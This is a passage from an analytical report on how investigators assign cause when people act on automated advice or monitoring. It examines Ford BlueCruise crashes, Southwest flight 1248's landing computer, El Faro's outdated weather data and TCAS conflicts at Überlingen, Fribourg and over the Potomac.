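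Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, expects a system to detect when a driver has looked away from the road for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only if the driver looks back at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for more than ten seconds in total, but the telematics data cannot show whether he looked back long enough to reset the count, so it is unclear whether this rule would have produced an alert.

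In Philadelphia the gaze data were more misleading. They showed the driver looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, and the system classified her as attentive with high confidence. But the single image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records ruled out a call or text message at that moment but would not have shown app use, and neither the police nor the NTSB could examine the phone's contents.

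Investigators tested whether holding a phone on top of the steering wheel could make the camera misread where a driver was looking. They put a volunteer in a parked Mach-E and matched his position to the image. When he looked at a phone held upright or sideways on top of the wheel, the system wrongly recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. It correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments when he looked at a marker on top of the wheel with no phone there.

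This test was a reconstruction. Investigators could not replay the original inputs through the system because the car had saved only one image of the driver. The volunteer who stood in for her was a man three inches taller. The test shows that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, which is how the NTSB words its finding, but not that she was reading one. It also casts doubt on an earlier telematics record, which has her eyes back on the road three seconds after her distraction alert. That record suggests she noticed the alert and obeyed it, but she might have been looking at the phone.

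After a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, the NTSB (2021) tested the same kind of car at the scene to find out which driver-assistance functions would engage there. Such a test can rule out some functions, but it can't show whether the driver had switched on any of the others.

### From distraction to overreliance

The probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicle because of distraction, "likely from the in-vehicle navigation system". The NTSB described this distraction as "stemming from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system" and disengagement from driving. It listed two contributing factors:

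- the inability of the car's partial automation, including its automatic emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda
- the Honda's position in the centre lane, where it may have stopped because its driver was drunk.

In Philadelphia the probable cause was again a failure to respond. The NTSB attributed it to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, likely from a phone, "stemming from overreliance on and misuse of" the system. The contributing factors were:

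- the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone
- Ford's inadequate integration of its speed management with BlueCruise, which permitted excessive speed.

Neither formal statement of probable cause mentions the monitoring camera's weaknesses, although the NTSB criticised them in its findings and asked Ford to correct them. In its press release, the NTSB (2026) says more loosely that overreliance "contributed" to both crashes, whereas the formal statements include it in the probable cause.

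Before blaming inattention, investigators have to show that an attentive driver could have reacted. The evidence for this is strong in the San Antonio case. The road was straight and lit, the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and a driver ahead had changed lanes in time. Neither that driver nor the Ford driver remembered any lights on the Honda, but police footage of its flashing hazard lights and a stretched bulb filament indicate that some were on.

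The Philadelphia case is weaker. Another car swerved around the stopped vehicles just ahead of the Ford, and its driver then lost control and hit the barriers. At her speed, the Ford driver should have been able to see the Hyundai for about five seconds, but the other car may have blocked her view for part of that time. With only two seconds of detection data, the NTSB could not tell when that car had moved aside. It still found that the Ford driver had adequate opportunity to react, though in its analysis it claimed only that an attentive driver keeping to 45 mph would probably have had enough time.

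The NTSB inferred that the San Antonio driver was overreliant on BlueCruise, as well as distracted, from his brief glances at the road, the two earlier alerts, and evidence that he understood the system. He had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and could discuss the system's functions. In Philadelphia, the NTSB based its inference on the earlier alert and the way the driver seemed to have held her phone to avoid another. It knew nothing about her experience with BlueCruise but reached much the same conclusion, so the San Antonio driver's familiarity cannot have been essential to the inference.

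### Is overreliance read back from the outcome?

Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that explanations such as "automation complacency", which the NTSB used in the Uber case, are circular. The NTSB had defined the term as self-satisfaction that can lead to non-vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is working properly. Green argues that the only evidence that the assumption was unjustified is the collision. He also asks how many uneventful trips would have justified it.

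Green draws on 2004 work in which Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised "folk models" for replacing one label with another and for being impossible to prove wrong. He thinks investigators would lose nothing by dropping the label "complacency". They can observe that someone monitored a reliable machine for a long time and that a collision followed. He argues that adding complacency as the link between the two shifts the cause from the company's working arrangements to the driver's state of mind.

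The objection applies to some earlier inquiries. The NTSB acknowledges that in several previous Level 2 crashes it inferred disengagement from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard, which is the circular reasoning the ATSB's guidance warns against. The San Antonio evidence is better because the telematics data would have contained the same two alerts if the Honda had never been there. The alerts show, independently of the outcome, that the driver was not watching the road.

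They do not show that he looked away because he was relying on BlueCruise. The NTSB says that overreliance occurs when someone uses automation "without properly monitoring it" or in situations it was not designed for. Under the first half of this definition, blaming his distraction on overreliance is nearly circular, because failing to watch the road is part of what counts as overreliance. Overreliance explains the distraction only if he would have watched more carefully without the system, and people also look at navigation screens while driving ordinary cars.

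Green's alternative also has a weakness, because it treats the loss of vigilance as inevitable for anyone in the same circumstances and so can't account for differences between people or systems. Researchers can measure drivers' beliefs before anything goes wrong. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 cars as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable also reported more non-driving activities. The answers are self-reported, but the researchers didn't infer them from a crash, and a different result could have been evidence against overreliance.

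Evidence about the individual would be more useful still:

- The same driver's gaze with the system on and off. If he looked at the screen just as much when steering himself, overreliance explains little.
- The same driver's gaze over months of use. Longer looks away as the uneventful miles added up would suggest growing trust.
- The gaze of other drivers on similar roads. If most BlueCruise users look away for half the time on a quiet motorway, the behaviour says more about the design than about one careless person.

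The available data barely allow the first comparison, because the module that recorded gaze in detail did so only while BlueCruise was on. The Philadelphia telematics include three earlier readings, taken over seven seconds, that show the driver's eyes off the road at about 77 mph with BlueCruise off or on standby. She may have been inattentive with or without automation, or she may only have been looking for the controls to switch it on. The NTSB also estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit, which could explain a failure to respond in any car.

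The NTSB cites field studies in which drivers did more non-driving activities and looked away from the road for longer at a time under Level 2 automation than when driving manually. These studies make overreliance plausible in San Antonio. But drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and they may choose quiet roads, where they would look away more even without it.

An experimenter can remove that problem by giving doctors, for example, the same cases and randomly assigning each doctor a correct recommendation, a wrong one or none. The groups given wrong advice and no advice would provide the two error rates used in the excess-share formula. Comparing the wrong-advice group with the correct-advice group would show how much accuracy doctors lost when the system failed. Recording each doctor's diagnosis before and after the recommendation would show who changed their mind, though committing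 to an answer first might make doctors less willing to follow the advice.

Such experiments can underestimate the effect of wrong advice in ordinary work. If half the recommendations are wrong, doctors may learn to distrust them, just as people spot hazards more easily when half the scenes contain one. Green makes a related point about driving studies, where participants are on high alert because they know researchers are watching. A realistic trial would make errors rare, so it would need many more cases to measure their effect.

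After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB asked the road-safety regulator to require Level 2 cars to record, at a minimum, whether the system was available, when it did not engage when requested, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. Those records would settle many disputes about a system's output. They would not include where the driver looked during manual driving, which investigators would need for comparison to test whether automation had changed the driver's gaze.

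## Transport accidents after incomplete or outdated advice

On 8 December 2005, Southwest Airlines flight 1248 landed in snow at Chicago Midway Airport, ran off the end of the runway onto a road and hit a car, killing a child in it. The pilots had used a laptop in the cockpit to check that the runway was long enough. Investigators could easily establish that the pilots had seen its advice, because the laptop had stored their entries and the cockpit voice recorder had captured them discussing the results. But according to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007), the pilots did not know the assumptions behind the laptop's figures.

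### What the landing computer left out

The laptop uses the aircraft's weight, the wind and the state of the runway to calculate where the aircraft will stop. It then displays the length of runway left over, called the stopping margin. Pilots describe the runway by its braking action, a grade (good, fair, poor or nil) based on reports from crews who have just landed.

The first officer entered an 11-knot wind from the east, which gave an 8-knot tailwind. Earlier crews had reported good or fair braking on the first half of the runway and poor braking on the second. The computer could not accept a mixed report, so he ran the calculation twice and got a margin of 560 feet for fair braking and 40 feet for poor. Southwest allowed its crews to land with any positive margin, but both pilots were worried about having only 40 feet.

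The screen did not show two of the assumptions behind these figures. One concerned the tailwind. Southwest prohibited landings with a tailwind above 5 knots if braking was poor, or above 10 knots if it was fair or good. When the wind entered by the pilot exceeded the limit, the computer used the limit instead. The screen displayed a tailwind of 8 knots, but the 40-foot margin was calculated for 5. With an 8-knot tailwind, the calculation would have had the aircraft stopping 260 feet beyond the end of the runway, and the computer would have shown the margin as a negative number in a red block.

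The other assumption concerned reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft by directing air from the engines forwards. The pilots believed the margins did not include it, so that using it would give them several hundred feet in reserve. The margins already included it for the 737-700 they were flying, though not for the other two 737 models that Southwest's pilots flew.

The margins also depended on the airline's choice of performance data. With the more cautious data that Boeing recommended, the calculated stopping distance would have exceeded the available runway even with fair braking.

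| Stopping margin in feet | Fair braking | Poor braking |
|---|---|---|
| As displayed | 560 | 40 |
| With the real 8-knot tailwind | 560 | −260 |
| With the real tailwind and Boeing's data | −260 | −2,070 |

The real tailwind makes no difference to the 560-foot figure because 8 knots was within the limit for fair braking.

Pilots who use printed tables can read such assumptions in the notes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, advised airlines that users of electronic calculators should know them too, but did not require it. According to the FAA's *Southwest Airlines Flight 1248, N471WN*, the agency's rules for landing calculations made before departure exclude reverse thrust, but no rule covered calculations made on arrival. A pilot used to the pre-departure calculations could reasonably have expected the arrival calculations to exclude reverse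 thrust too.

### The decision to land and the late reverse thrust

Southwest's rules required the pilots to divert. Its manual classified a mixed braking report by its worst term, so the runway counted as poor, and the tailwind exceeded the limit for a poor runway. The pilots knew the limit and had agreed to divert if braking was poor along the full length of the runway, but they did not know how to classify a mixed report. Southwest did not routinely teach this. Three of its other crews had just landed there with similar winds and reports that included "poor".

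After touchdown, the captain tried to engage reverse thrust but had difficulty moving the levers. His attention then turned to the autobrakes, an automatic wheel-braking system that neither pilot had used before. The first officer noticed that the levers had not moved and engaged reverse thrust himself, about 15 seconds after touchdown. It took full effect three seconds later. On the four Southwest aircraft that had landed before them, reverse thrust had taken full effect within four seconds of touchdown.

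The autobrakes were automated action and the stopping margins were automated advice, and the NTSB treated them differently. It gave the probable cause as the pilots' failure to use reverse thrust "in a timely manner", because their unfamiliarity with the autobrakes had distracted them. The contributing factors included four failings by Southwest:

- unclear and inconsistent guidance and training on landing-distance calculations
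- the programming and design of the computer, which did not present assumptions critical to the pilots' decision
- the plan to introduce autobrakes without a period of practice
- the lack of a safety margin in the landing calculation.

The pilots' failure to divert was also a contributing factor. The absence of a bed of crushable material beyond the runway was another, though the NTSB linked it only to the accident's severity.

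### Testing the parts of the finding

The NTSB simulated the landing with different uses of reverse thrust. Only one of the four would have kept the aircraft on the runway:

- As the pilots flew it, the aircraft would have needed another 753 feet to stop.
- With Southwest's usual procedure, under which pilots engage reverse thrust within two seconds and start reducing it at 80 knots, it would have needed another 1,351 feet.
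- With Boeing's procedure, which keeps reverse thrust on until 60 knots, it would have needed another 531 feet.
- With maximum reverse thrust from two seconds after touchdown until the aircraft stopped, it would have stopped 271 feet before the end.

So prompt reverse thrust would not have been enough. If the pilots had followed the airline's usual procedure perfectly, they would have gone further off the runway than they did, presumably because they actually kept maximum reverse thrust on to the end. The NTSB accurately wrote in its detailed finding that the pilots could have stopped if they had selected maximum reverse thrust promptly and maintained it, but its probable-cause statement omits that condition. The criticism of the pilots is still defensible, since Southwest let them use maximum reverse thrust at their discretion and three of the four earlier crews had used it.

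Diverting would certainly have prevented the accident, yet the NTSB ranked the failure to divert below the late reverse thrust. This fits the ATSB's complaint that the events closest to the crash tend to rank highest.

The evidence that the computer's display contributed to the accident is weaker. The NTSB found only that the pilots "may have elected to divert" if the computer had used the real wind, or if they had known that it already counted reverse thrust. A "may" would not meet the ATSB's 66% threshold. The NTSB had good reason to be cautious about the wind. Using the real wind would have produced a negative margin for poor braking, but the pilots had already ruled out landing in that case, and the margin for fair braking would still have been 560 feet. The reverse-thrust assumption probably mattered more, because it affected how much spare runway the pilots thought they had with fair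 braking.

The choice of data passes the counterfactual test more easily. The NTSB found that with Boeing's figures, negative margins for both grades "would have required the pilots to divert". The lack of a safety margin also passes the test. The usable runway was 5,826 feet long, so a 560-foot margin implies a landing distance of 5,266 feet. Adding 15%, as the FAA later advised, gives about 6,056 feet, 230 feet longer than the usable runway. The cause statement mentions the missing safety margin but not the choice of data.

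### The recommendations

In January 2006, seven weeks after the accident and long before it published a cause, the NTSB urged the FAA to ban airlines from counting reverse thrust in landing calculations. The FAA instead proposed a compulsory 15% safety margin. The industry opposed this, and in August 2006 the FAA issued voluntary guidance.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the FAA, differs in emphasis from the cause statement and begins its argument with the computer. The NTSB asked the FAA to require airlines to ensure that such computers "automatically and clearly display critical performance calculation assumptions" and to train pilots in those assumptions. To address the late reverse thrust, it asked that the pilot who is not flying check the reversers after every touchdown. None of these requests depends on the display having been the main cause. Hidden assumptions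 could mislead any crew using such a computer, whereas the distraction came from one airline's introduction of autobrakes.

Southwest made many changes without waiting for a rule. It added the 15% margin, counted reverse thrust the same way for all its aircraft, and displayed how much reverse thrust the calculation required. The computer no longer gave a margin if the tailwind was over the limit. Pilots also had to complete four practice landings before using autobrakes routinely, and some still engaged reverse thrust late during the first few.

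### A later overrun with accurate figures

On 26 April 2011, Southwest flight 1919 ran off the same runway after landing in the opposite direction. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (DCA11IA047), the crew had used the landing computer correctly. They first entered good braking. When they overheard another crew report fair braking, which the controller had not passed on to them, they ran the calculation again and got a margin of 210 feet.

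That figure was cautious. The computer calculated that the aircraft would stop after 5,086 of the 6,059 feet of runway available, leaving 973 feet, and the 15% allowance reduced that margin to 210 feet. The brakes performed as the computer had predicted. It had calculated a stopping distance of 3,586 feet after touchdown, and a Boeing simulation of the landing using the prescribed procedures gave 3,625 feet.

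But the crew had missed a checklist and had not armed the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that rise on landing and press the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. About eight seconds after touchdown the captain said, "I got no brakes". The crew engaged reverse thrust after about 16 seconds, which also raised the speedbrakes, but by then too little runway was left. If they had used the speedbrakes and reverse thrust on touchdown, they would have stopped with about 1,950 feet to spare.

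The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's delay in deploying the speedbrakes and reverse thrust. It listed the crew's inadequate monitoring and the missed checklist as contributing factors, and did not criticise the computer. Southwest now told pilots in its manual that the margin depended on the speedbrakes and on their selecting reverse thrust within two seconds, and that any delay made the calculation invalid. The crew had also entered the level of reverse thrust themselves, so they had far more reason than the 2005 crew to know that the margin included it.

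The delays in the two landings were almost the same length, but they differ in importance as causes. In 2011 the usual procedure would have stopped the aircraft easily, whereas in 2005 the aircraft would have run off the runway even with that procedure.

### The age of El Faro's weather data

The cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas on 1 October 2015 after sailing into Hurricane Joaquin on its way from Florida to Puerto Rico. All 33 people on board died. Investigators recovered the ship's voyage data recorder, which had recorded the officers on the bridge discussing where the storm was.

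According to the NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), crew members said the captain preferred the ship's weather-routing software, the Bon Voyage System, to other sources. The software mapped the hurricane's position and forecast track from files emailed every six hours. The storm data in each file came from the US National Hurricane Center but was usually about six hours old on arrival, because the Center tended to issue its new advisory just too late for the supplier to include it.

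Delays at the supplier and on the ship made some of the data even older. On the morning of 30 September, a fault caused the supplier to resend the previous file. When the captain downloaded it at 6.08 a.m., its storm data came from an advisory issued more than 13 hours earlier. He and the chief mate then moved their course slightly south. On the ship, the files went only to the captain's email account. One arrived at 11.02 p.m. on 30 September, but he did not download it until 4.45 the next morning, when its storm data was almost 12 hours old. A chief mate who had worked on both El Faro and its sister ship told investigators that on the sister ship the files also went straight to the bridge.

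El Faro's officers had fresher storm information on board. The Sat-C satellite terminal on the bridge printed the Hurricane Center's advisories within minutes of their release, but as text, so the officers had to plot the coordinates by hand. They also had satellite radio, the Weather Channel until about midnight, and two warnings broadcast by Coast Guard aircraft. The software's supplier would have sent current storm updates on request, but the NTSB told the US Senate that no one aboard requested any.

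The newer forecast was also more accurate. The last file the captain downloaded before that night contained a forecast for 8 a.m. on 1 October that was off by 62 nautical miles in position and 30 knots in wind speed. The forecast that reached the bridge at 10.53 p.m. was off by 25 miles and 5 knots.

### Whether current data would have changed the captain's mind

The third mate plotted the 10.53 p.m. advisory and phoned the captain twice, saying that by 4 a.m. they would be 22 miles from the centre of a strengthening hurricane and suggesting a turn south. The captain expected to be south of the storm by then and kept to his course. The second mate phoned at 1.20 a.m. to suggest another route, and the captain again said to carry on.

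These calls make it hard to show that the old data caused the sinking. The captain had heard the essential fact from the fresh advisory and had not acted on it, so he might have ignored a current map too. But he heard it over the phone from a junior officer, while the last map he had downloaded showed the storm further away. The NTSB acknowledged that he "may have felt confident" partly because of his older information.

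The weather data was also only the start of a long chain of events. The wind tilted the ship, which probably cut off the engine's oil supply and stopped the engine. Water came in through an open hatch, and loose cars probably broke a pipe in the hold. FreightWaves' *NTSB releases final report on El Faro investigation* quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as saying that even in that weather the ship "was not destined to sink".

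The NTSB concluded that El Faro was receiving enough weather information, and that the captain "did not use the most current weather information for decision-making". It also found that he did not do enough to avoid the hurricane and should have returned to the bridge after the mates' calls. Occupational Health & Safety's *El Faro's Captain, Owner Faulted by NTSB* (2017) summarises the cause as his failure to avoid the hurricane despite numerous opportunities, and names the operator, TOTE, as contributing through poor oversight and an inadequate safety management system.

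The NTSB found that TOTE had contributed to the accident by failing to ensure that officers practised bridge resource management, in which they share information and question one another's decisions. This failure had some bearing on how the captain received advice. The NTSB found no direct evidence that TOTE had pressed him to keep to schedule, but thought that "inherent pressure" could have influenced him.

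### Could the deciders have known?

On flight 1248, the computer showed the 8-knot tailwind on a red background and printed the limits below it. The pilots could tell from this that the wind was too strong for poor runway conditions, but not that the computer had calculated the stopping margin for a weaker wind. One manual explained this substitution, but Southwest's training did not cover it.

The pilots could have looked up reverse thrust in the main operations manual and still got the wrong answer. Two of the manual's three relevant passages were incorrect until a week before the accident, and one was still incorrect on the day. The pilots had even less chance of discovering that Boeing's data would have given a different result, because Southwest had no procedure for checking the computer against another source.

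El Faro's captain had another source of storm information, and he noticed that it disagreed with his software. At 5.03 a.m., with the ship already in serious trouble, he said they were getting "conflicting reports" about the storm's centre. He compared this to navigation receivers: "you got five GPSs—you gonna get five different positions." He seems to have taken the conflict for ordinary disagreement between instruments, but one report was half a day older than the other, which the NTSB thought he most likely did not realise. It also doubted that he knew both reports came from the Hurricane Center. If he didn't, the agreement he had mentioned the previous morning would have reassured him more than it should have.

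The supplier could have made it easier to find out how old the data was. The software's manual said that users had to request the separate storm updates, but elsewhere it suggested that the regular emails would contain the latest data. The NTSB still addressed none of its El Faro recommendations to the supplier. After flight 1248, by contrast, it had named the computer's design as a contributing factor and asked for changes to every similar device. One possible reason for the difference is that El Faro's officers could get the missing information from a printer on the bridge.

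Colleagues' knowledge is useful evidence of what a decision-maker could have known. Most of the Southwest pilots whom investigators interviewed knew that the 737-700's margins included reverse thrust, but some did not, so the accident crew's mistake was not unusual. On El Faro, the mates recognised that the ship was heading for the hurricane, but they did not know that the software was running hours behind. The third mate remarked that the Weather Channel was describing a more powerful storm than the software showed, and he later worked out the danger from the printed advisory. However, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), in a passage reproduced in The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*, concluded that neither the captain nor the deck officers knew about the built-in delay.

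## Mid-air collisions despite automated warnings

The pilots at Midway and the captain of El Faro had minutes or hours to question their figures, but pilots on a collision course have less than a minute. Two automated systems may warn of the danger in that time. A conflict alert in the control centre or tower warns the controller that two aircraft are getting too close. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) in the cockpit warns the pilots directly, whether or not a controller has noticed the conflict.

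### How TCAS works

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with data such as altitude. Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, explains the calculation that follows. The delay before each reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, R, and successive replies show how fast it is closing. Dividing one by the other gives the time left:

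τ = R / (−dR/dt)

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS typically issues a traffic advisory when τ falls to 48 seconds, telling the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend, normally at 1,500 feet a minute. TCAS can later call for 2,500 feet a minute or reverse the direction, but it never tells pilots to turn.

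TCAS is a last resort, and its designers assumed that the controller would no longer play a part by the time it issued a resolution advisory. That assumption is doubtful. If TCAS issues an advisory 35 seconds before a collision, aircraft closing at 700 knots are still 6.8 nautical miles apart. Controllers in Zurich in 2002 had to keep aircraft at the same height 7 nautical miles apart. A controller who noticed a conflict only as the aircraft reached that limit would therefore give an instruction at almost the same moment as TCAS.

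### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany despite automated warnings. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a Bashkirian Airlines Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet, in airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled from Zurich.

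One controller was covering two workstations several metres apart while a colleague rested. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict but could not reach him, because Skyguide's direct telephone line was under maintenance. So was Zurich's automatic conflict warning. The last seconds before the collision went as follows:

- 36 seconds: The controller has just told the Tu-154 to descend. Its TCAS tells the crew to climb, while the 757's TCAS tells its crew to descend. Both aircraft descend.
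- 29 seconds: The controller tells the Tu-154 again to descend, and to hurry. He says the other aircraft is at "two o'clock", ahead and to the right, when it is at ten o'clock, ahead and to the left.
- 22 seconds: TCAS tells the 757's crew to descend faster.
- 13 seconds: The 757's crew report a "TCAS descent" to the controller.
- 8 seconds: TCAS tells the Tu-154's crew to climb faster.
- 0 seconds: The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

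Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). It named two immediate causes: controllers did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tu-154's crew followed the instruction to descend even after TCAS had advised them to climb. It also named three systemic causes:

- The aviation world had not integrated TCAS properly, and the rules from ICAO, national authorities, manufacturers and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory.
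- Skyguide's management did not ensure that controllers staffed every open workstation throughout the night.
- For years, management had tolerated one controller working alone during quiet periods at night while the other rested.

The guidance on resolution advisories was so contradictory that each crew could have justified its descent from an official document. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, advised pilots to always follow an advisory. One ICAO document said that pilots must avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but another said that nothing in the TCAS procedures should prevent captains from using their best judgement. The Tu-154's operations manual described the crew's eyesight and the controller's instructions as the main protection against collision, with TCAS as an additional means.

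### Was TCAS itself a cause?

Ladkin argued that using the collision-avoidance system was a cause of the accident, although the equipment worked as designed. The 757's crew descended only because they followed the system's procedures. Without its advisory, the 757 would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tu-154 would have passed about 600 feet below, so the system's use passes the counterfactual test. The argument is sound, and the gap would probably have been wider than 600 feet, since the aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original level.

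But the controller's instruction passes the same test, because the Tu-154's crew would presumably have climbed if he had said nothing. Either piece of advice alone could have separated the aircraft, but together they brought the aircraft to the same height. The ATSB, which counts only factors that increase risk, would probably not list the use of TCAS, but it could list the contradictory rules about when to obey it. The 757's crew escaped criticism, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

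TCAS can reverse its advisories if the first manoeuvres aren't working. At Überlingen the two aircraft stayed at nearly the same height all the way down, yet the BFU found that the conditions for a reversal had not been met. Ladkin also concluded that the conditions themselves were faulty, because they did not trigger a reversal when the aircraft were on an obvious collision course.

Ladkin doubted the BFU's main remedy, which was to require pilots to follow resolution advisories. Researchers had proved the TCAS logic correct for two aircraft, but he had found an arrangement of three that nobody had shown it could resolve. The Tu-154's captain may have thought he was in such a conflict. He could see the 757's lights on his left, and the controller's mistake led him to believe that there was another aircraft on his right that TCAS was not displaying.

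The controller gave the wrong position seven seconds after the advisory, when the captain had already ordered the descent, so the supposed third aircraft might explain why he kept descending but not why he started. The practical case for the mandatory rule is also strong, because two coordinated advisories work reliably only if both crews follow them. That reliability may justify accepting a rare failure with three aircraft.

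### What the German report left out

Eurocontrol asked for an independent review of the German report. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, compared the BFU's 19 recommendations with the causes it had identified. Some recommendations, such as recording sound at controllers' workstations, dealt with problems in the investigation. Two others concerned the accident but matched none of the stated causes. One called for better planning of maintenance work and better information about it, and the other for a backup telephone system.

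Johnson thought the BFU might have recommended these changes after only partly analysing the causes behind them. The BFU's timeline, headed "Events in both Cockpits", began less than 14 minutes before the collision, while Johnson's began nearly four hours before it, when the controllers came on duty. He later decided that even this was too late. Skyguide had planned the maintenance before then, and he criticised the BFU for saying little about how a company should assess the risks before such work.

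His review shows how where a timeline starts can affect which causes investigators find. A timeline that starts in the cockpits makes the conflict between the controller and TCAS the central event, while one that starts with the maintenance plan raises the question of why the controller was working without a telephone line and his usual automatic warning. Investigators need both timelines to explain why he gave a late instruction that contradicted TCAS. The courts dealt with Skyguide's failings separately, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of its employees.

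### The warning from Japan

Regulators had seen a similar conflict 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines aircraft and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS told its crew to climb, but the captain followed the controller. The other aircraft, a DC-10, also began descending, as its TCAS instructed. The crews saw each other in time, and the 747 passed narrowly beneath the DC-10 after a violent manoeuvre that injured about 100 people.

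Japan called for international action, but ICAO had not resolved the contradictions in the rules by the time of the Überlingen collision. Skyguide also had warnings from two earlier near-collisions with similarities to the events before Überlingen, and Johnson concluded that the Swiss authorities had missed chances to learn from them.

The Japanese case makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a crew following the controller instead of TCAS. It is weaker evidence that a clear rule would have saved the Tu-154. To do so, the rule would have had to reach the airline's manual and training within 17 months, and the captain would have had to follow it while a controller urged him to descend.

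On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO for a rule that pilots should follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. ICAO then changed its procedures accordingly.

### Fribourg, June 2011

A near-collision in Switzerland tested the clarified rule. On 10 June 2011, a controller in Geneva cleared a Germanwings Airbus to descend to 25,000 feet but entered 28,000 feet in the control system. A Hahn Air business jet, cleared to 27,000 feet, was climbing towards the Airbus. None of the five controllers involved noticed the discrepancy. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* uses radar, radio and TCAS data to reconstruct what followed.

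The Airbus crew received a TCAS advisory to descend and the business jet's crew received one to climb, and both crews obeyed. Nine seconds after the business jet's advisory, another Geneva controller told its crew to "descend immediately". They stopped climbing and then descended for 18 seconds while the advisory to climb was still active. The controller realised that TCAS was probably issuing instructions too and told them to follow it, but by then the aircraft were very close.

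This time TCAS reversed its advisories once the business jet was 100 feet below the Airbus. It told the Airbus crew to climb and the business jet's crew to keep descending. Radar showed the aircraft 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically at their closest. The Airbus's TCAS recorded a smallest vertical gap of 130 feet, and the conflict-alert log recorded 236 feet.

The Swiss Accident Investigation Board listed the crew's decision to follow the controller instead of TCAS as one of three direct causes, alongside the mistaken clearance and the failure to notice it. The crew followed the controller even though international rules were no longer contradictory and ranked TCAS above the controller, and even though both of the business jet's pilots had completed a recurrent training course about ten weeks earlier.

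The rule also did not stop controllers from giving conflicting instructions. The business jet's crew could not report their advisory because the radio frequency was too busy. The Airbus crew reported theirs, but to controllers in Zurich on another frequency. The business jet's transponder had sent its advisory to the radar stations, yet the Geneva controller had to infer that one existed. In 2004 the BFU had recommended sending resolution advisories to controllers automatically. If the Geneva controller had seen the business jet's advisory on his screen, he would have had good reason not to tell the crew to descend.

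### The Potomac collision, January 2025

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the tower's alert and the jet's TCAS both worked as designed.

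The helicopter was flying a charted route that crossed the approach to runway 33. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told its crew about the jet, then 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes pilots responsible for avoiding the other aircraft by eye. The NTSB concluded that he had probably picked out the wrong aircraft, since the jet was one of several points of light close together in the dark.

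The tower's conflict alert came 26 seconds before impact. It consisted of a sound, the letters "CA" flashing beside both aircraft on the radar display, and an entry in a list of conflicts. Events then moved quickly:

- 20 seconds: The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. At about the same time, the jet's TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic".
- 17 seconds: The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of the helicopter's pilots briefly presses a microphone switch, which blocks most of the instruction.
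- 15 seconds: The instructor pilot says that he has an aircraft in sight and again asks for visual separation. The controller approves.
- 7 seconds: The conflict alert stops. It starts again only at the moment of the collision.
- 1 second: The jet's crew see the helicopter.

### What the tower's alert could tell the controller

Three separate calculations can trigger the tower's alert. One detects aircraft on converging straight paths, another detects conflicts during manoeuvres, and the third detects aircraft that are already close. All three produce the same sound and the same flashing letters, so the controller has to work out how serious the conflict is.

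Most alerts do not require action. Controllers in Washington often received them for aircraft that were flying apart, or for conflicts they had already dealt with. During the half-hour before the collision, the alert was audible in 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. The same alert could sound through several transmissions, so there may have been fewer than 18 separate alerts. Radar replays show five alerts in the last 18 minutes before the collision.

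The NTSB cites a 2007 study in which Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 alerts from 22 air traffic facilities. Controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts in airport areas. When they did act, it was usually before the alert began. The NTSB puts the share of nuisance alerts at 81% to 87% and warns that so many unnecessary alerts may make controllers slower to respond to a critical one.

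There is little evidence that this happened in Washington. The controller spoke to the helicopter crew six seconds after the alert began, having spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. The alert may not have prompted him, because he recalled noticing the conflict during his normal scan. The assistant controller heard the alert, but the supervisor did not remember it.

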